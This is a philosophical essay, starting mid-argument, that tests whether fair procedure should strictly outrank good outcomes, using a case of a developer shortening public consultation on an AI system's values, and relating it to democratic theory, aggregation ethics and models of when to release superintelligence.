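Another problem is that equal status supports limits on outcomes as well as a fair procedure. Roussin (2019), in *Deux conditions de la légitimité démocratique* ("Two Conditions of Democratic Legitimacy"), argues that nobody can justify a democratic procedure without appealing to a value such as equality. If a majority votes to exclude some citizens from future elections, the result violates that same value. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, likewise derives an equal say, liberal rights and an economic minimum from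 a single principle of public equality, which he uses to explain both democracy's authority and its limits.

In *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*, Brettschneider concludes that we should weigh procedure against outcome case by case. In his example, a judge, Margaret, must decide whether to strike down the result of a national referendum. One colleague would always uphold the people's vote, and another would strike it down whenever it conflicts with democratic values. Margaret instead compares what democracy loses if she overrides the vote with what it gains if she protects people's rights. This weighted view is narrow because it counts gains to equality and autonomy rather than gains in welfare generally.

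The case for giving the public a say over AI values has a similar structure. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people set an AI system's values with leaving the choice to experts in ethics. People are unsure which values are correct, or whether there is a correct answer, so experts can't justify their choice by showing that it is correct. A democratic process is meant to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say.

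Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument of this kind is that experts who chose an AI system's values would be coercing its users. The argument succeeds only if the values can coerce users, this coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, and a democratic process could make it legitimate but an expert process could not. They find serious difficulties here and suggest combining expert judgment with public participation. Their argument also depends on uncertainty, so it is weakest where people are surest about what is at stake. Few people doubt that a million extra years of healthy life would be good, but they may still disagree about whether that good justifies cutting a consultation, so some uncertainty remains.

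### Who puts procedure strictly first?

Very few democratic theorists think fair procedure should always come before good outcomes. Halstead sorts them by when they would accept an undemocratic procedure. Pure instrumentalists would accept one whenever it led to better results. Among hybrid theorists, who combine instrumentalism with proceduralism, some would give up democracy if it produced any injustice, however small. Halstead places Barry in this group, based on a 1995 book. Many more, including Christiano, the philosopher Joshua Cohen and Rawls, would tolerate mild injustice to keep democracy, but not severe injustice.

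All of them therefore accept what Halstead calls High Stakes Instrumentalism. Suppose people can choose between two sets of feasible procedures, and every procedure in the first set would produce a severely unjust result, while none in the second would. The principle says that people ought to choose from the second set because of the results. It can support either democratic or undemocratic procedures, depending on which would avoid the injustice.

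Ranking fair procedure strictly above good outcomes is incompatible with the principle. The table compares what each view implies when an undemocratic procedure would produce better outcomes than any democratic one.

| View | It would prevent severe injustice | It would prevent mild injustice | It would bring a large benefit, with no injustice at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism that counts welfare | Use it | Use it | Use it |
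| Hybrid with an exception for any injustice | Use it | Use it | Keep democracy |
| Hybrid with an exception for severe injustice | Use it | Keep democracy | Keep democracy |
| Strict priority for procedure | Keep democracy | Keep democracy | Keep democracy |

Halstead thinks that hybrid theorists have underestimated how often their exception applies. He argues that all existing democracies regularly produce severe injustice in most areas of policy. On drugs, for example, he cites figures that ecstasy causes acute harm once in every 10,000 exposures and horse riding once in every 350. Yet selling ten grams of ecstasy in Florida carried a minimum sentence of three years in prison. If expert control would prevent such injustices and no democratic procedure would, hybrid theorists must favour expert control. Halstead is unsure whether experts would do better, but he has shown that most proceduralists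 cannot dismiss the question as irrelevant.

Halstead names Waldron as the one possible exception. He says that Waldron's 1999 book *Law and Disagreement* arguably endorses pure proceduralism, but that Waldron appears to have moved away from it by 2006. Brettschneider classes both Waldron and Christiano's 1996 work as purely proceduralist. Roussin says Waldron would regard a steep cut in company tax and a doubling of it as equally legitimate if each came from a proper vote, and would even allow a majority to vote to abolish democracy.

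But these are claims about who has the authority to decide. Waldron separates whether a decision is legitimate from whether it is right. In *Participation* (1998), he denies that participation is special because it has moral priority over other rights. If a majority votes to limit religious freedom and the decision stands, he does not think this means the right to participate outweighs the right to religious freedom. The two rights concern different questions, so he considers talk of weighing them inappropriate. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron assumes a society with democratic institutions and a commitment to rights, and considers reasons about both outcomes and process. Someone could agree with all this and still think that the developer in the early-release case ought to choose option S.

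Roussin defends a lexical priority of procedure, a term taken from Rawls. For Roussin, a legitimate democracy must always follow fair procedures, but its decisions need only tend to be good over the long run. A bad law can still be legitimate, because citizens can keep debating it and change it. France, for example, created civil partnerships in 1999 and, after years of further debate, opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2013. But Roussin considers a decision illegitimate if it escapes democratic control altogether, however good it is.

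Roussin ranks procedure first mainly because somebody would otherwise have to judge when an outcome is bad enough to set the procedure aside. Citizens disagree about that, so weighing procedure against outcomes in each case would reopen the dispute that the vote was supposed to settle. This is a good reason to deny officials a general power to overrule votes they dislike, but a much weaker reason to refuse a benefit that nobody disputes. Judging whether a procedure was fair can be just as contentious, and Roussin's ranking requires that judgment every time.

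Roussin's position also differs from the strict ranking because it concerns democratic legitimacy, and so does not settle what people ought to do all things considered. Roussin also says that the slightest procedural flaw is not enough to make a decision illegitimate, so a decision might well be legitimate even if the consultation was one day short. Roussin does not claim that the argument for liberty carries over, and says in a note that Rawls's reasons for his ordering have nothing in common with the reasons for putting procedure first.

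### Preventing injustice and gaining benefits

Hybrid theorists make exceptions for injustice. Halstead says that they let only substantive rights limit democratic rights, and he notes that a result could in principle be very bad without violating anyone's rights. A hybrid theorist can therefore support overriding a democratic vote to stop a massacre but refuse to do so for an enormous gain in health.

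In the early-release case, we can give each option a further number, J, which is 1 if the option avoids severe injustice and 0 if it doesn't. On a strict reading of the hybrid with an exception for severe injustice, we compare J first, then procedural fairness, and then outcomes. If neither option involves severe injustice, F is (1, 1.000, 0) and S is (1, 0.999, 1,000,000). They tie on J, so F still ranks first because its procedure is slightly fairer. S wins only if choosing F would be a severe injustice, which would change F to (0, 1.000, 0).

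Failing to provide a benefit can be an injustice. Halstead counts rich countries' low spending on foreign aid and medical research as severely unjust, because it leaves very poor people without the minimum that others owe them. He points out that the eradication of smallpox, which foreign aid helped to achieve, saved at least 50 million lives for about $300 million. If the million life-years in option S would go to poor children who would otherwise die of malaria, then by his reasoning the exception seems to apply. If a million comfortable people would instead gain one healthy year each, going without that year would violate nobody's right to a minimum, so the exception doesn't apply and one day of comment outweighs the whole gain.

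Whether the hybrid theorists accept this result depends on how strictly they rank procedure above outcomes when there is no severe injustice. Rawls is the clearest case, because his priority rule covers the political liberties. He could treat the loss of one comment day as mere regulation, but he could not accept Taylor's voting lottery, however much extra wealth it produced.

Cohen's wording is looser. In a passage Halstead quotes, Cohen says decisions should also advance the general welfare, but that political equality will "normally override other considerations", except the most fundamental requirements of justice. "Normally" allows exceptions, and a very large gain in welfare could be one.

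Christiano sounds stricter, holding that, beyond the protection of democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum, democracy is "entirely intrinsically justified from the egalitarian standpoint". But this leaves open whether values other than equality could ever outweigh that justification. Christiano also distinguishes reasons that undercut democracy's authority from reasons that may outweigh it while leaving it in place, and a vast benefit could be one of the latter. According to the University of Arizona's description of the 2008 book *The Constitution of Equality*, persistent minorities and the lack of a basic minimum weaken democracy's authority. If that authority can be weaker or stronger, it is natural to think that a large enough benefit could sometimes outweigh it.

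Halstead's classification is therefore a better guide to what these theorists say about injustice than to what they would say about vast benefits. The early-release case is a problem for any of them who ranks procedure strictly first when no severe injustice is at stake. Rawls gives the central political liberties this strict priority, while Cohen and Christiano can give procedure great weight and still choose option S.

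## Why does a trivial flaw set against a vast benefit count against the ranking?

A strict ranking of procedure over outcomes implies that the smallest procedural flaw outweighs every possible benefit, and the early-release case turns this into an objection. Option F keeps the full public consultation on an AI system's values and brings no extra benefit. Option S cuts one day from a comment period and brings a vast one. The objection runs:

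1. If fair procedure has lexical priority over good outcomes, the developer ought to choose F, however large the benefit of S.
2. If the benefit of S is large enough, choosing F is wrong.
3. Therefore, fair procedure does not have lexical priority over good outcomes.

The conclusion follows because nobody ought to do what is wrong. Premise 1 only states what lexical priority means as a guide to action. Anyone who wants to keep the ranking therefore has to reject premise 2.

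Premise 2 is hard to reject because it claims so little. It doesn't imply that outcomes always, or even usually, outweigh procedure. People who weigh procedure against outcomes accept it even if they give procedure enormous weight, since a large enough benefit would still lead them to choose S. Someone could also accept it while thinking that nothing would ever justify torture or barring an ethnic group from the consultation, since S involves neither. An even weaker premise, that some benefit is large enough to make S permissible, would refute the ranking, because the ranking implies that choosing S is wrong.

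### Lives and headaches

The best-known strict ranking in ethics puts one human life before any number of mild headaches. Smith reports that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called this principle "obviously true". Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a similar case in which a driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop the train with a lever, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. Curran thinks it would be wrong not to pull the lever, no matter how many passengers there are. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, discusses an example from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think it should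 do so however many viewers are watching.

If these judgments are right, one consideration can take priority over a total benefit of any size. A defender of option F may not be able to extend this to the day of comment, because in both examples one person faces something terrible and everyone on the other side faces something slight. In the early-release case, the loss of a day of comment can be the slight harm, while people on the other side face something terrible.

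| Case | What strict priority protects | What each person on the other side stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The train | A man's life | Some time |
| The television station | Relief from painful shocks | Part of a football match |
| Early release that prevents deaths | One day to comment | Their life |
| Early release that saves time | One day to comment | One minute |

Believing that one life outweighs any number of headaches gives no reason to believe that every worse harm outweighs any number of lesser ones. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, considers the principle that anything worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches. If a mild ankle sprain is slightly worse than a headache, one sprain would then be worse than billions of headaches, which Norcross calls "wildly implausible". Strict priority for procedure is even harder to believe, because a sprained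 ankle is at least worse than one headache, whereas a lost day of comment is not worse than one death.

Norcross rejects the headaches principle too, partly because people accept extra road deaths mainly for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, but most people don't think the government has a duty to impose one. Somebody might reply that voters elect the governments that set speed limits, so a fair procedure makes the extra deaths acceptable. Norcross answers that many of the victims are children, who can't vote, and that only about 39 percent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections.

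*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) gives a shorter argument using small risks of death. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because on average five of them would die. It also seems better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a day-long headache. If so, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

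The most persuasive example of strict priority fails if Norcross is right. Even if it holds, it doesn't help option F, because a day of comment matters far less than a life.

### A million deaths or a trillion conveniences

The difference between a grave loss and a slight one matters most to people who limit how far small benefits to different people add up. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, distinguishes three positions. On fully aggregative views, everything adds up, so enough small benefits can outweigh any large one. On non-aggregative views, nothing adds up, and we should help whoever has the strongest individual claim. On partially aggregative views, harms add up only when those on the two sides are similar enough in seriousness.

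Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a partially aggregative view to explain two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* explains this view. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, with stronger claims weighing more.

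Suppose that option S would prevent a million deaths. The strongest claims belong to the people who will die if the developer chooses F. The competing claims belong to people who would lose a day to comment, most of whom would never have used it. That loss is too slight to count against a life, so on Voorhoeve's view the developer should choose S, even if S saved only one person. Adding more people who want to comment would make no difference, just as adding passengers makes no difference on the train. A non-aggregative view also favors S, because the strongest individual claim is a claim to go on living. Limits on adding up small benefits therefore count against the lexical view here, since under those limits one life outweighs any number of lost comment days.

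The usual reasons for these limits support the same conclusion. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes counting a person's claim only if one could sympathise with their wish to put it before the strongest rival claim. It is easy to sympathise with a patient who wants the system released a day sooner, but hard to sympathise with someone who would rather have another day to comment than let the patient live. Curran also reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument that weighing trivial losses against a grave one disrespects the person facing the grave loss, who in this version of the case is the patient.

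Suppose instead that S would bring a trillion small conveniences, each saving somebody one minute of waiting. Together they would save about 1.9 million years, so a fully aggregative view could well favour S. A view that limits aggregation compares the claims individually. If losing a day in which to comment is far more serious than waiting a minute, the minutes don't count, and the developer should choose F however many minutes S would save. Here the limits do help the lexical view, because they explain how a reasonable person can turn down such a large total.

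But Voorhoeve's view helps a defender of F only if the defender adds a different kind of complaint, perhaps about people's standing as equals, and shows that it is much more serious than a minute's wait. Voorhoeve's claims concern well-being, and someone who would never have commented loses none when the period ends a day early. If the added complaint is only slightly more serious than the wait, the minutes still count, and there are a trillion of them. The eight billion people now alive could each save 125 minutes, and limits on adding across different people don't stop anyone from adding up the minutes in a single life.

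Partially aggregative views also have problems. Mann defends them in *The relevance view*, but reports an argument by the philosopher Patrick Tomlin that they violate plausible consistency requirements. Even if those problems can be solved, such a view can show at most that F is right when the alternative offers only trivial benefits, whereas the lexical ranking requires F even when the alternative prevents a million deaths.

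### When the stakes are very high

A more general argument for choosing S starts from the idea that moral rules give way when enough is at stake. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future should settle many of today's most important decisions. They want to persuade even readers who think the best outcome isn't always the right one to bring about. These readers may accept side-constraints (rules against doing certain things to people even for a good end) and prerogatives (permissions to favour one's own interests). Greaves and MacAskill propose that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply, and any prerogatives are comparatively minor.

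One reason Greaves and MacAskill give is the common complaint about Kant, who held that people should not lie even when a friend's life depends on it. They also point to wartime, when people plausibly lose some ordinary permissions, such as permission to spend money on luxuries or to live with their families. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that public morality gives more weight to consequences than private morality does. Greaves and MacAskill suggest this is partly because public decisions tend to have higher stakes.

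If a full-length comment period is a minor constraint, the developer ought to choose S when a million lives depend on it. But the principle doesn't settle whether the constraint is minor. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some prohibitions may be absolute, perhaps including the one against torture, and a strict proceduralist can say that the requirement of fair procedure is also absolute. We can reject that answer only by judging that cutting one day from a consultation is nothing like torturing someone, a judgment few people will find difficult.

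Mogensen uses Scanlon's television station example to reply to an earlier version of the argument, from 2019. With enough viewers watching the match, the total value of their enjoyment can be as high as anyone likes, but the station should still rescue Jones. High stakes alone therefore don't decide what people ought to do. This is a good reply to the principle in its general form, but the stakes in Scanlon's example are all small pleasures. The example gives no reason to think that a minor constraint would still hold if breaking it would prevent a million deaths.

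Curran raises a related worry about benefits that are large but very unlikely for each person. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund AI security research that lowers the risk of death for a hundred million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research saves fifty lives on average, but it improves each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran argues that people who are sceptical about adding up small claims should regard each person's claim to the research as extremely weak.

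Option S might have the same structure if nobody can tell in advance whose lives it would save. Spread evenly over eight billion people, a million prevented deaths give each person a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at one in a million, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying equals the risk of driving 62,500 miles. Most people would gladly give up a day in which to comment to avoid that risk. So S offers much more than F even when judged by each person's prospects.

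The philosopher Charlotte Unruh, whom *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes at length, denies that there is a general duty to do the most good. She thinks people should help others often enough but may choose whom to help and how. The essay answers with the case of a person whose finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would hardly be decent for that person not to press it because saving the stranger would do nothing for the cause of music.

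Even if Unruh is right, her view doesn't support the strict ranking. Latitude about helping might permit the developer to choose F, but it doesn't make choosing S wrong, as the ranking does.

### Insults and claims of justice

A proceduralist may object that the flaw in option S looks trivial only because we measure it in days. We express people's equal status by treating them equally, and we can clearly show contempt by treating them even slightly unequally. Suppose a developer gave everyone thirty days to comment except the members of one ethnic minority, who got twenty-nine. Few of them would miss the extra day, but everyone would understand that the developer regarded them as inferior.

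This is a good reason not to judge procedural wrongs by how much time people lose. But S takes a day from everybody, and even an unequal loss need not be an insult. A storm might cut off the internet in one region on the last day of the consultation, and the developer might decide not to reopen the consultation because a million people would die in the meantime. People in that region would have had less of a say than others, but they could hardly claim that the developer had treated them as inferiors.

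Even a real insult is not worse than any number of deaths. Norcross argues that if any misfortune is worse than any number of lesser ones, death is the most likely candidate. He finds even that hard to believe, because one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. An insult is a much weaker candidate. The people who would die under option F also have a complaint about their status, since the developer would be letting them die to give others one more day to comment.

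Someone else might agree that the developer should choose S, but deny that welfare has outweighed procedure. People who are about to die have a claim of justice on anyone who can easily save them. If claims of justice belong in the first rank alongside fair procedure, the million deaths count there too, and fair procedure can still come strictly before gains in comfort or wealth.

This is a reasonable position, but it abandons the ranking in premise 1. If lives and fair procedure share the first rank, they conflict in the early-release case, and somebody has to decide how many lives make up for a loss of 0.001 in the procedure score. That is a weighted view of the things in the first rank. The alternative is to put lives strictly before procedure. A developer would then have to abolish public consultation if doing so saved one more person, and a government would have to impose Norcross's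 50-mile-per-hour limit, and then a lower one, whatever the voters wanted.

The position also does nothing for people who have no such claim, like the million comfortable people who would each gain a healthy year.

### Large numbers and uncertain benefits

Nobody can picture a million deaths, so perhaps nobody should trust their reaction to the case. Norcross similarly doubts judgments about pains that last for millions of years. But people often underreact to large numbers. Norcross notes that people give generously when television shows one child who needs an operation, but may give less when a disaster threatens thousands of children. If people underrate large numbers, the case for S is stronger than it feels.

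The objection works with small numbers too. Norcross imagines a man called Fred who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a neighbouring town's headaches when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. We can change the example so that Fred works for the developer and has the only key to the hall where people can hand in their comments, on the last day of the consultation. If he stops to rescue the baby, the hall will stay shut and the consultation will be a day short. Fred should rescue the baby, but if fair procedure comes strictly first, he should keep walking.

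Doubts about large numbers are a bigger problem for defenders of strict priority than for its critics. The defenders claim that no benefit, however large, can outweigh even a trivial procedural flaw, so their claim has to hold for arbitrarily large numbers.

The ranking is supposed to hold in every case, including those with no uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, defines lexical priority by what people have reason to do when they know for certain that the higher consideration applies. So if the ranking gives the wrong answer when a developer is certain that one day's delay would cause a million deaths, adding uncertainty doesn't make it right. In practice no developer could be certain of this, but how closely real decisions resemble the case is a separate question.

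Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't help defend the ranking. Suppose S has only an even chance of saving the million. The ranking still selects F, but most people who would choose S to save a million lives would also choose it for an even chance of saving them. Norcross makes a similar point about killing an innocent person to cure headaches. Most people would object just as strongly if the victim instead had to play Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber revolver that had only one empty chamber.

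A defender could limit the ranking to cases in which the developer is certain that the procedure has a flaw. But Huemer points out that almost nothing has a probability of exactly 1, so a priority that applies only at certainty would almost never apply and would have little point. If the priority also covers risks of a flaw, it faces different difficulties.

### Accepting the verdict

The remaining reply is that the developer should choose F and let the million people die. Serious thinkers have accepted conclusions at least as hard to accept. Huemer cites the nineteenth-century English theologian Cardinal Newman, who thought that one venial sin, a lesser sin in Catholic teaching, was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Opponents of strict priority accept unwelcome conclusions too. Norcross concludes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should allow the killing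 of an innocent person to spare enough people a headache.

But Norcross reaches that conclusion from premises most readers already believe, for example that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Newman could appeal to a theology in which every sin offends God. A strict proceduralist needs a comparable reason to give absolute weight to the last day of a comment period. The arguments from self-respect and equal status support giving procedure great weight, but a person can accept them and still choose S.

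Saying that fairness and human lives are too different to compare doesn't help defend the lexical ranking. Norcross considers the same suggestion about a death and a vast number of headaches. If two options are incomparable, neither is better and they aren't equal. On one common rule, an act is permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so both options are wrong. On another, an act is permissible if no alternative is better, so both are permissible. Neither rule makes one option obligatory and the other wrong, as the lexical ranking does with F and S.

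The verdict is hardest to accept when the people who would lose the day are the same people who would die. Norcross uses such a case to argue against the idea that killing one person is worse than letting any number die. A bomb will destroy all life on Earth if a sensor in an amusement park detects anyone there at noon. Dick has wandered into the park, and with ten seconds left Jane can prevent the explosion only by shooting him. If she doesn't, Dick dies anyway, along with everyone else.

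Suppose that everyone entitled to comment on the AI system's values would die if its release came a day later. If they all asked the developer to choose S, their consent might make the shorter consultation fair, so the two options would tie on procedure. But if one person refused, and that left the shorter consultation slightly less fair, the ranking would require the developer to let everyone die, including the person who refused.

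## How close do real decisions about AI values come to this case?

The early-release case compares a tiny procedural flaw with a vast and certain benefit. Most actual complaints about how companies choose AI systems' values concern much larger flaws, and nobody knows how large the benefits are. These differences don't make the strict ranking right, but a company that leaves the public out altogether can't defend itself by pointing out that one day of public comment matters less than a million lives.

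### From a lost day to no public say

A developer can cut a comment period short or consult a panel that doesn't match the population. It can collect the public's views and ignore them, or give people no way to appeal the system's decisions. It can also choose the values alone, without public authority.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to grade such flaws, using a scale from L0 to L5 for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Its example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At L0 the company writes the rules. At L1 it consults the public but decides how to use the answers. At L2 the public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them on grounds it fixed in advance. At L3 the company has no veto. At L4 it also commits to starting a binding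 process whenever a certain condition arises. At L5 democratic bodies that check one another decide when and how to hold such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its power, for example by asking whether the participants represent the people affected, understand the issue and have time to deliberate. A process can have much power and little quality, or the reverse. They place the Oversight Board's review of Meta's decisions about individual posts at L4 because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta does intend its Community Forums on AI to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, which puts them at L1.

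The table gives invented examples of each flaw.

| Flaw | A version that could be trivial | A grave version |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened comment period | Everyone loses the last of 90 days | Only professional lobbyists have time to reply |
| Unrepresentative panel | A panel of 1,000 has a few too many retired people | Whole countries that use the system have no members |
| Ignored input | The developer rejects one popular suggestion and explains why | The developer had settled everything before it asked |
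| No route of appeal | The appeals office opens a week late | Someone whom the system wrongly refuses a benefit can never challenge the refusal |
| No public authorisation | The developer alone picks the default date format | The developer alone decides what the system tells voters about candidates |

Short comment periods and unrepresentative panels range from slight flaws to severe ones, so some of them must be trivial. Ignoring the public is harder to excuse, because a sham consultation gives people no influence however long it lasts. The lack of a way to appeal is as serious as the decisions people would have appealed. A lack of public authorisation seems trivial only when the subject is trivial, and for date formats it may not be a flaw at all.

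Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles for an AI constitution falls well short of a process that is complete except for one day. Ovadya and colleagues think it arguably reached L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject them. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri complains that the company's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment and uses none of its lessons. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic did use one clause from the public's version to train a model it released, but one clause adopted at the company's discretion falls far short of a public decision. The panel was also entirely American, although Claude has users in other countries.

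Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two deficits that a longer comment period would not fix. The "opacity deficit" is that people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision. The "political community deficit" is that the system's principles lack the backing of a self-governing public. Abiri proposes that a jurisdiction's citizens draft a constitution for AI, for example through public hearings and citizens' assemblies, and that developers be required to use it when they train any frontier model for that jurisdiction.

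By this standard, even option F in the early-release case could have a grave deficit. F gives the public every planned day to comment, but if the developer may ignore the comments, F is only at L1. The difference between F and S would still be trivial, because S has the same deficit and just one day less for comments. A developer therefore can't cite that small difference to show that its process is nearly fair.

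### Does legitimacy outrank good results?

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri argues that careful drafting by a company cannot replace democratic authorisation, because "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". The sharpest example is a dispute from February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but thinks that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI picks bombing targets, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

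None of this ranks legitimacy strictly above good results. Even if good results can't replace legitimacy, it doesn't follow that legitimacy always matters more. Abiri doesn't discuss what to do when public authorisation would result in a great many deaths, and the argument doesn't depend on the answer.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri treats legitimacy as a separate aim of regulation, to be pursued alongside alignment. The paper's proposals are closer to weighing fair procedure against other goals than to always putting it first. Abiri would require public authorship of the rules for systems that substantially affect speech, people's opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions. For other systems, publishing and registering the rules may be enough, which keeps the requirement proportionate. Under a strict ranking, cost could not justify a less fair process, even for a spell-checker.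 A defender of the ranking would have to say that a fair process itself requires less for such systems.

By legitimacy Abiri means public acceptance, which would also be an odd thing to put strictly first. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that the bare forms of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. If acceptance came strictly first, a publicly accepted censor would outrank a less accepted one who did far less harm.

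*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* strictly protects some of the content of an AI's values, rather than the procedure for choosing them. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan separate the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. They support public processes for challenging an AI's rules, but they also want a "non-negotiable floor" under which an AI should be as competent as it can be within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, an assistant may help write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial or help arrange a bribe, even where most people find bribery normal. A fair vote could not lower this floor, so where the two conflict, Kazeev and Phan put certain norms ahead of democratic procedure. They call absolute honesty and lawfulness utopian, however, and in practice settle for a standard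 deliberately higher than that of the surrounding society.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They say people widely want legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability in government, and warn that superintelligence could undermine them. For instance, if a machine could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was acceptable. They think some of these norms may need extra protection and others "may have to be abandoned". Their final table of aims doesn't list legitimacy, but it does include the capacity to make decisions quickly, or else to slow development until decision-makers can keep up.

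Bostrom and colleagues don't rank their aims, and they hope a good policy would achieve each of them to a high degree. Their method fits a weighted view much better than a strict ranking, because they try to say how the prospect of superintelligence should change the emphasis people give to an aim, however much they gave it before. Someone who gives procedure a large but finite weight can take this advice and care somewhat more about speed, but a strict ranking doesn't allow that adjustment.

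Ovadya and colleagues openly weigh competing considerations. They see a stronger moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The early-release case therefore refutes only the view that any loss of legitimacy outweighs every possible gain, which a reader might attribute to these writers but none of them holds.

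### What a delay would cost

A fair process often delays a benefit without destroying it, and how much harm the delay does depends on what happens to people in the meantime. If an arthritis treatment arrives a day late, most patients lose one day of relief. But when a lifesaving treatment is delayed by a day, the people who die that day never benefit from it.

The best-known recent estimate comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day from ageing, disease and other causes, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In his simplest model people have 40 years left to live on average without it. With it, everyone would face the same low risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing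 everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33 percent.

The calculation counts only people alive now. Including everyone who would never be born if humanity died out would make a large risk of extinction much harder to accept. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that counting only living people is not the stance to endorse all things considered, but could be part of a more plausible view.

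Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m1 the rate with it (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging the formula in his appendix shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

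(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, they should wait about eight months. By then, one more day of safety work would add as much life expectancy as that day's deaths would take away. Launching a day earlier or later would make almost no difference, so a developer would gain almost nothing by cutting a day from a consultation.

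If the risk instead starts at 5 percent, launching at once is the best choice in the model, and each day of waiting shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 25 days. That figure is too high for a short delay. The model's death rate of 2.5 percent means 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, whereas the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual number of deaths, a day of waiting shortens the average person's life expectancy by about two days. Across eight billion people, that is still more than 40 million years of life, far more than option S brings.

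The early-release case isn't far-fetched under these assumptions, but they describe the launch of a superintelligence that makes people live for centuries. A company choosing the values of its next chatbot can't claim that releasing it a day earlier would save 170,000 lives. Bostrom doubts that even AI just short of human-level general intelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A day saved at release helps patients only if the trials and distribution also start a day sooner.

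A real decision also matches this case only if the consultation delays the release. Developers can consult the public about values while they train and test a system, in which case the consultation postpones the release only if it finishes last. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once a system is ready, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the system itself. A three-month consultation during an eight-month safety pause would not delay the release.

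Waiting can itself be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that can do an extra month of research before it continues. The research makes later development safer, but existing systems remain a hazard in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only while the added safety outweighs that hazard. Bostrom adds that a pause may shift work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. These are good reasons to fear an open-ended delay, but they apply much less to a consultation with a fixed end date.

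Competition can make waiting for a fair process less harmful or more harmful. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. If a rival would soon release a similar system anyway, one developer's delay deprives the world of little. But the rival may have consulted nobody about its system's values, in which case the delay could leave people with a system whose values were chosen by a worse process.

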